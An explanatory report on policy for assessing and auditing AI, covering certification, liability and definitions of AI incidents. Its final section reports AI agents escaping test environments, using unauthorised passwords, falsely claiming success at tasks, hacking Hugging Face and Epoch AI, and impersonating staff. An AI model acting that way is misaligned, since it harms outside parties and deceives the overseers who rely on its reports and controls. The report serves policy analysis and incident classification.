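The case for letting companies choose whether to be assessed is that nobody yet knows the best way to assess frontier AI. A compulsory scheme would write today's methods into law, while a voluntary one lets assessors try different methods and lets the state remove bad assessors before anyone has to rely on them. A voluntary scheme also gives new assessment firms time to train staff.

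Voluntary accreditation sometimes attracts untrustworthy companies, although the usual objection is that only careful ones will volunteer. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, and found that these sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did not check applicants strictly enough to keep them out. Edelman did not find this problem with a rival seal that had stricter checks. Much will therefore depend on how demanding California's criteria are, and on whether IVOs give clients bad results when they deserve them.

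A voluntary scheme can also become hard to avoid if a large customer insists on it. American hospitals do not have to seek accreditation from the Joint Commission, a private body, but most get it because Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, accepts it as proof that a hospital meets its conditions for payment. Similarly, if California bought AI only from developers that had passed an IVO's assessment, few large developers would stay out. The state's agencies already have access to Anthropic's models, and StateScoop reports that the state has recently tightened its requirements for AI vendors.

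Singapore has also taken a voluntary route, with a programme to accredit AI testers. The country has focused more on finished applications than on the models inside them. In a 2025 pilot, the government-backed AI Verify Foundation matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. Suitable test data seldom existed, so the testers had to create it, and they often needed to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Accreditation helps a hospital or bank find someone who can do that work, but it does little to get a frontier developer tested if the developer would prefer not to be.

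### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law also covers what access auditors get, how long audit results must be kept and what must be published. The group campaigns for such laws and commented on the Illinois bill.

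The audit supports the law's other duties. A frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, update it every year, and publish a report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. An auditor can check fairly conclusively whether a company followed its own framework. It is much harder to judge whether the framework was good enough, and a company that promised little could pass easily. The audit is still a large improvement on having none.

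The Transparency Coalition groups the laws of California and Illinois with Virginia's HB 797, which is much weaker. The Virginia law directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, which the state's lawmakers might consider in early 2027. Of the three states, only Illinois requires anyone to undergo an audit.

The main objection to the Illinois approach is that there may not be enough people to carry it out. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents the complaint that the law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The complaint is partly right. Accountants and cybersecurity firms already know how to check whether a company followed a written procedure, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit. But few people can judge tests of dangerous capabilities,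 and developers compete to hire them.

The EU's 2017 law on medical devices required outside assessors to re-examine thousands of products under stricter rules, but there were too few assessors. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines, for some devices until the end of 2028, because hospitals would otherwise have run short of equipment. A state short of AI auditors would face a similar choice between delaying the rule and accepting bad audits. Bad audits would probably be worse, because they are harder to notice than a delay.

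Illinois could reduce this problem by first requiring checks that auditors can already do, such as comparing records against the framework, and adding deeper tests of models later. It could also accept auditors that California has designated, once there are any. California has a scheme for recognising assessors but does not guarantee them customers. Illinois would provide those customers, so the two laws would work better together than separately.

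### Which products need an outside assessor in the EU

For most of the uses that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration. It does not have to hire a *notified body*, which is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. A notified body must be independent of the provider.

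Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. They include systems that recognise faces at a distance, sort people by sensitive characteristics or infer emotions. The provider can still do the assessment itself if it has fully applied official European standards or the Commission's substitute for them. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. When the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

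AI in a regulated product must follow the rules for that product. Under the AI Act alone, the triage assistant's provider could do the assessment itself. If the assistant also counts as a medical device, a notified body will usually have to assess it, as with most software that informs treatment decisions. Two assistants that do nearly the same job could therefore face very different scrutiny because their makers described them differently.

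Where a notified body does examine a biometric system, it can see the data that the provider used for training and testing. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. Most outside evaluators of frontier models have not had comparable access. The certificate lasts no more than four years and can be renewed after a new assessment. The provider still chooses and pays the notified body, which creates a conflict of interest.

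Self-assessment is reasonable in that it spares thousands of small companies the cost and delay of outside assessment, and national authorities can still demand the documents, order fixes or take a product off the market. But the authorities will mostly investigate after a complaint, and people turned down for a job or a loan seldom know that an AI system's error was the cause. The EU could sensibly have required outside assessment of the largest recruitment and credit systems, which affect the most people and whose makers can best afford it.

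General-purpose models have separate rules that do not involve notified bodies. Developers of the most powerful models can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which generally commits them to evaluation by independent external evaluators. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption accounts for the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason not to search very hard.

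### Government testers

A government that does not trust companies to choose their assessors can test AI systems itself. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, its first with developers. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on how to test models and reduce their risks.

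The best argument for government testing is that some tests require secret knowledge. A private tester cannot lawfully know which facts about nuclear weapons would most help someone build one. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's warheads, to find out whether Anthropic's models would reveal such information. A government agency also doesn't depend on contracts from developers to stay in operation.

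CAISI's agreements are voluntary and do not let it stop a release. A developer can decline testing. Anthropic kept one of its Claude models out of UK AISI's pre-release testing in 2026, according to eWeek. CAISI therefore has a reason to be lenient, as an unpaid private evaluator does.

Secrecy is another problem. CAISI may tell a developer about a weakness without telling the public whether it found anything. Instructions for making a weapon should stay secret, but the public could safely learn more than it usually does, such as which version CAISI tested, for how long, and whether the developer fixed the faults before release.

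Government testers also answer to politicians. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the institute, now CAISI, and gave it more responsibility for national security and American competitiveness. That September CAISI published a harsh evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models in the comparison to follow an attacker's planted instructions. The finding may well be correct, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports of American AI. Readers would have more reason to trust the comparison if an institute in a third country repeated it.

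Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, using powers that CAISI lacks. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or recall the model.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts helps the European Commission decide which models to evaluate. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal warning called a qualified alert, and the Commission can then open an evaluation. This is a good arrangement because the experts do not work for the developers and do not need their permission to send an alert. But the experts can only advise, and the Commission may hesitate to act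 against an American technology company because it also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government objects to EU rules on such companies. Publishing at least a summary of each alert and the Commission's response would make alerts harder to ignore for political reasons.

### The White House accord

The United States had no comparable federal law in the autumn of 2026, but on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a pledge at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The immediate cause was that OpenAI's AI systems had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

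Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes four points in the accord. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They are also to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Outsiders are to assess these controls, and an independent committee of each company's board is to review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

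The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

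Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards that the auditor would presumably check, and the company writes those standards itself. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on New Year's Eve and then not hear from the auditor for a year.

The commitment also leaves open whether the auditor will test models or only read policies, what it may see, and who will read its report. Almost everything that makes an audit useful depends on these details. Desai objected that the accord does not define the assessors' qualifications, and the new deadlines do not change that. A few weeks of paperwork by a firm that has never tested a model might count as much as the months METR spent inside Anthropic.

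Still, a pledge like this has some advantages over a law. The companies agreed to it in one meeting, while California's criteria may not exist until 2028. It covers several of the leading American developers, and journalists and investors can ask a company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor who the auditor is. The pledge would be much more useful if the companies published each auditor's name, the scope of its audit, the access it had and the date of its report. If a company refused, the public would have some reason to doubt its audit.

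The pledge's greatest weakness is that a company can abandon it when it becomes expensive. Delaying a profitable model because of the auditor's findings could cost far more than the audit, and the accord does not require companies to delay.

### The federal bills

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would make safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

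The objection blocked the shortcut, but the Senate could still debate and vote on the bill in the ordinary way before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. After that, supporters would have to introduce it again. Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing for the bill, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November. By early December, less than a month remained, and Duball had reported that the president opposed federal legislation.

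A separate group of senators had been negotiating a broader bill. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators' draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. By the end of that month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

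The draft federal law would let officials block a release, which neither the state laws nor CAISI's agreements can do, and this would give developers a strong reason to cooperate with their assessors. But it would also override state AI laws, possibly including the annual audits in Illinois. That might be a good exchange if the federal law required its own audits and there were enough qualified people to carry them out. Otherwise, officials might have to rely on a developer to tell them that its model was dangerous before they could block it.

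## Who answers when a certified system fails

When people ask who was responsible for harm done by an AI system, they may mean what caused the failure, who had a duty to prevent it, or who must pay. If a faulty cell in an electric bicycle's battery starts a fire, the cell is the cause, the bicycle's maker had a duty to check its batteries, and the shop or an insurer may have to pay if the maker has gone bankrupt.

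### Fault and strict liability

Under *fault liability*, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this as the general rule in California, and it is also the general rule in most other places. The bicycle's owner would have to prove that the maker was careless, perhaps by skipping a test, and that this caused the fire. Under *strict liability*, the maker must pay if a defect in its product caused the harm, even if it was careful. The owner still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

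A certificate is mainly evidence that a developer took care, so it helps much more against a negligence claim than against a strict liability claim.

A developer can face both fault and product liability claims, although American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead. A deployer mostly faces fault liability for how it chose, installed and supervised the system. A user, such as someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with a crime, also mostly faces fault liability, but an employer usually pays for its employees' mistakes at work. An assessor neither makes nor sells the product, so the injured person normally has to show that the assessor was careless and owed them a duty despite never having dealt with them.

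Nobody can collect damages from the AI system itself. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), AB 316 would stop defendants who used AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. That bill became law in California in October 2025.

### A patient harmed after an update

Suppose a hospital uses version 4.2 of the triage assistant described earlier, whose certificate lapses if the model changes. The developer announces version 4.3, which runs on a newer model, and the hospital installs it without getting it reassessed. A man comes in with what he calls indigestion. The nurse records the second-lowest urgency level and then looks at the assistant's suggestion, which is the same. The man is having a heart attack. He waits four hours and suffers permanent damage.

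To find the cause, engineers run the patient's notes through both versions of the software. Version 4.2 puts him in the second-highest level, which would have overridden the nurse's judgment and got him treated within minutes. The nurse's mistake and the update therefore both caused the delay. If version 4.2 had also missed him, the update would have made no difference, and the lapsed certificate, though embarrassing for the hospital, would have had nothing to do with the harm.

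The hospital had a duty not to rely on a version that no independent assessor had checked. The developer had a duty to test version 4.3 properly and to warn customers that the certificate no longer applied. The assessor never saw version 4.3 and had no duty to vouch for it.

A court would probably hold the hospital liable for installing the update, and also for the nurse's mistake if a competent nurse would not have made it. The developer might also be liable, for poor testing or because version 4.3 was defective. In many places the patient can collect the full amount from either of them, and they then have to divide it between themselves. Their contract may set each share, and software contracts often limit what the developer has to pay.

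If the developer updated the assistant without telling the hospital, most of the blame moves to the developer, because the hospital could not reassess a change it did not know about. The hospital might still bear some blame if it had signed a contract that allowed silent updates, or if its monthly reviews had already shown the assistant getting worse.

If the hospital ignored a limit, it bears most of the blame. Suppose it was short of staff and had stopped requiring nurses to examine patients before seeing the software's suggestion. The developer's instructions prohibited this, so the hospital would have little excuse. But the developer could easily have foreseen that a busy department would take this shortcut, and could have made the software withhold its suggestion until the nurse entered a level. A court might well reduce the hospital's share of the blame for that reason.

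The assessor becomes involved if the fault was already present in version 4.2. Suppose other hospitals had complained that the assistant overlooked heart attacks in patients who mentioned indigestion, and the assessor received the complaints but never read them. The developer knew about the fault and is most to blame. The hospital did nothing wrong by trusting the certificate. The patient could argue that a careful assessor would have refused to issue it, so the hospital would never have used the assistant. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on the country he sues in.

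### Should a certificate protect the developer?

Early drafts of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, planned for companies to volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care in exchange for protection from some liability.

The argument for this exchange assumes that few companies will volunteer for a demanding assessment unless they gain something from it. This is plausible, although pressure from large customers could also lead companies to volunteer.

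One premise of the case for voluntary certification is that ordinary fault liability gives careful developers too little certainty. Courts decide what counted as reasonable care only after someone has been hurt, and AI has little settled practice for them to consult. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* argues that a voluntary process would make the law more predictable for developers and reward them for acting early.

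The scheme depends on the premise that a certified developer has probably taken at least as much care as a court would demand. If that is true, courts can reasonably start by presuming that the developer was careful, as long as the injured person can present evidence to the contrary. But the premise is less likely to hold if the certifier is lenient, and developers who choose their own certifier may prefer a lenient one. The Judiciary Committee also reported that Fathom, the sponsor, considered itself one of a handful of organisations qualified to become a certifier, which gave it an interest in making certificates valuable.

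The strength of the protection changed greatly between versions of the bill:

| Version | Effect of certification in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | A complete defence for anyone sued over injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| 1 May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| 5 January 2026 | No presumption in the official digest |
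| 9 September 2026 (enacted) | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. |

The Judiciary Committee described the March version as near-total immunity. In its example, a company puts certified self-driving software in its vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and the family cannot recover anything from the company or the developer. The company would even have a reason not to investigate problems, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.

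The committee objected more generally that a protected developer has little financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose an extra $1 million test would prevent $5 million of expected harm. The test saves the developer a net $4 million if it has to pay for the harm, but if its certificate protects it from liability, the test costs it $1 million and prevents only, perhaps, some bad publicity. This weak incentive matters more for AI than for a coffee pot because AI standards are new and will leave out dangers that the developer is often the first to notice.

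The objection is decisive against the March version but weaker against the May one. The May version's presumption protected only developers whose model was certified when the injury happened. Certifiers also had to say which updates would require a new certificate, so the maker of version 4.3 could have lost its protection. In an ordinary fault case, the injured person already has to prove carelessness, and a presumption of care is no defense to a strict liability claim. The presumption might still have led judges to dismiss some cases earlier or made juries more sympathetic to the developer.

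That compromise did not become law. LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that a Senate committee held the bill back on 23 May 2025. In October, Axios reported that Fathom would return with a different type of legal protection, and the January digest on BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* does not mention the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the amendments that produced the final wording. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, a court may consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, and failing to meet such a standard does not by itself create liability.

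The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, had asked for something close to this. They said that a company can already argue in court that it followed good standards, and that an injured person should be able to respond that the standards were poor. The enacted rule lets the hospital's patient ask what the assessor tested, on which version, and with what access. A presumption could have made those questions less important.

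Supporters of stronger protection have a precedent. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's most rigorous approval process. But the FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on each of those reviews, and manufacturers could not choose their reviewer. Protection on that scale would be premature for AI while developers can choose their assessors and there is no agreed way to test for the worst risks.

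### When the certifier missed a fraud

The best-known test of an assessor's own liability concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, was PIP's notified body. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed that approval three times and certified the implants' design in 2004.

From October 2002, PIP secretly filled many implants with an unauthorised gel of its own. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Courts convicted its managers of fraud, but the company could not compensate its victims, so thousands of women sued TÜV. They needed to show that TÜV had a duty to prevent the harm PIP caused and should compensate them for it.

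According to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017), a German court in Frankenthal rejected one patient's claim in 2013. Her case later reached Germany's highest civil court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what notified bodies had to do. In February 2017 the EU court ruled that they had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if there were signs that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to do their job. Taylor Wessing (2017) noted that national courts would still apply their own rules on when a failure leads to liability.

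That June, the German court dismissed the patient's claim. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) says that German courts rejected claims against the company in more than 240 decisions, and that Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts also rejected claims against it.

French courts reached a different result, partly because of PIP's purchasing records. The criminal investigation found that PIP bought none of the authorised gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants that should have contained it. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing accounts. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, this mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

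TÜV had a serious defence. It argued that PIP bought many raw materials for many products, so an auditor could find the shortfall only through a complicated calculation that nobody had a reason to do. It also said that the rate of reported ruptures stayed average for such implants until late 2009. The French criminal courts had treated TÜV as one of the victims of the fraud. Still, auditors who check purchases of the main ingredient should notice a year with none, so the French courts have the stronger argument. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warns other notified bodies that a manufacturer's fraud may not excuse them if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it.

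The French courts disagreed about how far TÜV's liability went. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total. It rejected another 6,205 claims because the documents did not show that those women had the certified model. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a Paris court held TÜV liable only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010.

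In May 2023 the Cour de cassation partly overturned the Aix ruling. The Aix judges had blamed TÜV for certification marks going back to April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the judges themselves found that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch at an audit in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasised that the court had quashed all or part of the appeal rulings and sent the case to a court in Lyon. The court upheld the finding about the mismatch but left open which women TÜV must compensate, so each account left out something important.

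Some women had received larger awards by then. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) cites lawyers who said the Aix court had awarded 13 women an average of €16,555. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe 2024 rulings in which the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable.

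An AI assessor could face a similar anomaly. Suppose a developer declares three large training runs, but its records show enough computing for five. An assessor who reads those records and asks nothing would be in much the same position as TÜV. An assessor who never requested them might escape liability, which would give assessors a reason to request fewer records. Assessment standards should therefore list the records assessors must examine and require some surprise checks. The EU's 2017 law on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

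Assessors should not have to pay for every failure they miss, because few would then examine the most dangerous systems. It is fairer to make them pay for ignoring warning signs or skipping required checks. Even those payments could bankrupt a small organisation. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the risk.

### Software under the EU's new product law

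The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes strict liability much more important for AI because it defines software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's machine or on the developer's servers. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, people disputed whether software counted as a product. Member states must apply the new directive from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

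Under the directive, a manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep a product safe. If version 4.3 was defective, its developer could not avoid liability by showing that version 4.2 had been safe when the hospital bought it, or that the hospital had agreed to the update. If the model inside the assistant was defective, the company that made it could also be liable. If the hospital had substantially modified the assistant, it could become liable as a manufacturer.

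The patient would still have to prove his case, but the directive makes this easier. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems cannot trigger this presumption until they apply, though the rules for medical devices might. A certificate is not a defence in itself, but developers can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence.

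The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, so someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system cannot claim under it. It also does not apply to assessors, or to hospitals that only use a product. Claims against them depend on national rules, which usually require proof of fault. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims involving AI.

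### What insurers are doing

Victims can't collect damages from a liable company that has no money, as PIP's patients found. Insurance can solve this problem, but some insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general business policies, for use from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

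Insurers' caution is understandable. They can usually cope with one hospital's mistake because most other hospitals will not make the same one at the same time, but a fault in a widely used model could harm patients in a thousand hospitals at once. Insurers also have few past claims to help them set prices, and models change so quickly that old claims may be a poor guide.

Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that work badly. The AI Underwriting Company links its insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard.

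Linking insurance to audits is promising because an insurer loses money when an assessor is too lenient, whereas a developer may benefit. But this incentive extends only to losses the insurer would have to cover. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $50 million one. Insurers are therefore better placed to enforce good practice for triage assistants than for the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

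Insurance could also help enforce conditions of use. An insurer could require the hospital to report every new version of the assistant and refuse to cover versions that nobody has assessed. The hospital would then have a strong reason to check that version 4.3 had been assessed before installing it. If it installed an unassessed update anyway, it would have to compensate the patient from its own funds, so the law should require it to hold enough insurance or reserves to pay.

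## What counts as an AI accident, incident or near miss

Better records of AI failures would help insurers, but the people who keep these records disagree about what to include. Aviation has largely settled this question, with definitions based mostly on facts that investigators can observe.

### Accidents and incidents in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the definitions that most countries use. The British version, in the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), covers events from when someone boards an aircraft to fly until everyone has got off. Such an event is an accident if the aircraft kills or seriously injures someone, suffers damage that would normally need major repair, or goes missing. Injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other do not count.

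The definition of a serious injury is just as specific. It includes a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that starts within a week, any broken bone except a simple fracture of a finger, toe or the nose, and burns to more than 5% of the body. ICAO counts an injury as fatal if the person dies within 30 days. The aviation safety site SKYbrary quotes this limit as being "for statistical uniformity only", meaning that it lets two countries record the same crash in the same way.

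Singapore's Ministry of Transport and others define an incident as any event other than an accident that affects or could affect safety. It is a serious incident if an accident was highly probable. Deciding this requires judgment, so the British guidance lists typical examples, such as a near collision, a landing on a closed runway, or the crew needing emergency oxygen. Some of the examples count even if the safety equipment worked, such as a cockpit fire that the crew put out with an extinguisher.

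In aviation, the term "incident" excludes accidents, but most writers on AI use it for everything, including deaths. Separate terms are clearer. An *accident* causes serious harm, an *incident* endangers safety or causes lesser harm, and a *near miss* is an incident that almost causes harm.

### Four definitions for AI

In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) broadly defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. If harm is plausible but has not happened, it calls the event an *AI hazard*.

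The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets the rules for inclusion in the database, a public archive run by a nonprofit. The database accepts alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Editors do not decide whether the allegation is true, but they do ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

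The other two definitions are legal and much narrower. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident". California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. The law counts a model as frontier if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Definition | Harm that counts | Events without harm |
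|---|---|---|
| ICAO, accident and serious incident | Death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft | Included if an accident was highly probable |
| OECD, AI incident and hazard | Injury; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Included as hazards if harm was plausible |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm of almost any kind beyond ordinary inconvenience | Included if something outside the system prevented the harm |
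| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Not included |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Included only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

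Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt, even if the thief is a foreign intelligence service. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to events that result in harm. This was a mistake for stolen weights, because the developer cannot get them back and may never learn what the thief did with them. Aviation treats a missing aircraft as an accident without waiting for proof that anyone died, and the theft of weights should likewise count as an incident without proof of harm.

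### Five hard cases

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine he can safely take, follows its wrong answer and spends three days in hospital. This is an incident under the OECD's definition. The AI Incident Database would also count it as one, because he relied on the answer. If he had ignored the answer, the database would have recorded at most an "issue", its term for a danger that has not yet led to a harmful event. The EU definition could apply if the harm was serious enough, but SB 53's would not, because nobody had lost control of the model.

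Cases involving suicide are harder to classify, because the family and the company often dispute in court what part the chatbot played in the death. Aviation avoids this problem by excluding self-inflicted injuries, which is sensible for aircraft. The same exclusion for AI would leave out some of the worst cases, because a chatbot, unlike an aircraft, can persuade people to harm themselves.

Fraud raises a different problem, because the AI system may have worked as its maker intended. In September 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims. The AI Incident Database counts this as one incident. It also fits the OECD definition, which covers the use of a system as well as its malfunction. The EU Act refers to an "incident or malfunctioning",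 which leaves some doubt about whether it covers the criminal use of a tool that worked as intended. The losses are far too small to count under SB 53.

Recording such frauds is useful because they may show a developer that its product makes impersonation too easy. But the police and the banks can usually do more about them than an engineer looking for a fault, and they are so common that they can obscure malfunctions. Of the 148 incidents that the database added from May to July 2026, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, classed 27 as scams and 25 as political influence operations. Only 11 involved AI agents or AI-assisted hacking. Anyone studying malfunctions should count deliberate misuse separately.

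The definitions differ most when a safeguard fails or nearly fails without causing harm. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and reports it to the developer, it counts as a hazard under the OECD definition and the AI Incident Database would file it as an issue, but neither legal definition covers it.

Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. This counts as near harm, but it usually would not if the robot detected the problem and shut itself down. The rule keeps a public archive from filling up with attacks that a filter blocked. Aviation-style reporting would include both robots, just as it includes fires that the crew extinguished, because the need for an emergency shutdown shows that every earlier safeguard failed.

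Bias may be invisible in any single decision. Suppose a lender's AI system assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, and rejects 200 from the first and 300 from the second. About 100 people in the second group have probably lost a loan because of the bias, but nobody can tell which 100, and each rejection letter looks normal. The OECD definition covers this as a series of events that violates people's rights, and the EU definition covers it if the lender broke EU discrimination law. In the AI Incident Database, it would count as an incident if a source identified the group and the decisions, but a study that found only a statistical disparity would count as an issue. SB 53 does not cover it. A system for reporting individual events will rarely find such bias, so the lender has to compare outcomes between groups itself.

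The last case happens inside an AI company and affects nobody outside it. During a coding test, an agent finds a password that nobody meant it to have, uses it to leave the test environment, copies the answers from another server and claims to have solved the task. This might count as a hazard under the OECD definition. The AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that stay within testing, and the EU definition requires harm.

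SB 53 could apply because the agent deceived its developer. But the law excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, and the event must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that preferred not to report the escape could easily argue that the risk was not materially higher.

Such a case becomes much easier to classify once the agent affects someone else. The AI Incident Database lists one of Anthropic's hacking tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target. Across four runs, the model kept going after recognising that the company was probably real. The database also reports that in late October 2026, agents in a safety test by the firm Trajectory Labs tried to break into the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment before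 they broke into Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had stopped them right after the escape, few of these definitions would have covered the escape, although the agents would have had the same fault.

AI needs something like aviation's list of typical serious incidents. Such a list could include an agent using a password nobody gave it, an agent hiding an action from its operator, a dangerous request getting past every filter but the last, and an outsider noticing a failure before the company does. Engineers can recognise these events without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

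### Why counts are not rates

A definition lets people count incidents, but a count alone does not show whether a technology is getting safer. Aviation authorities usually divide the number of accidents by the number of flights or flight hours. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* notes that air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The total number of deaths has fallen much less, because people now fly far more.

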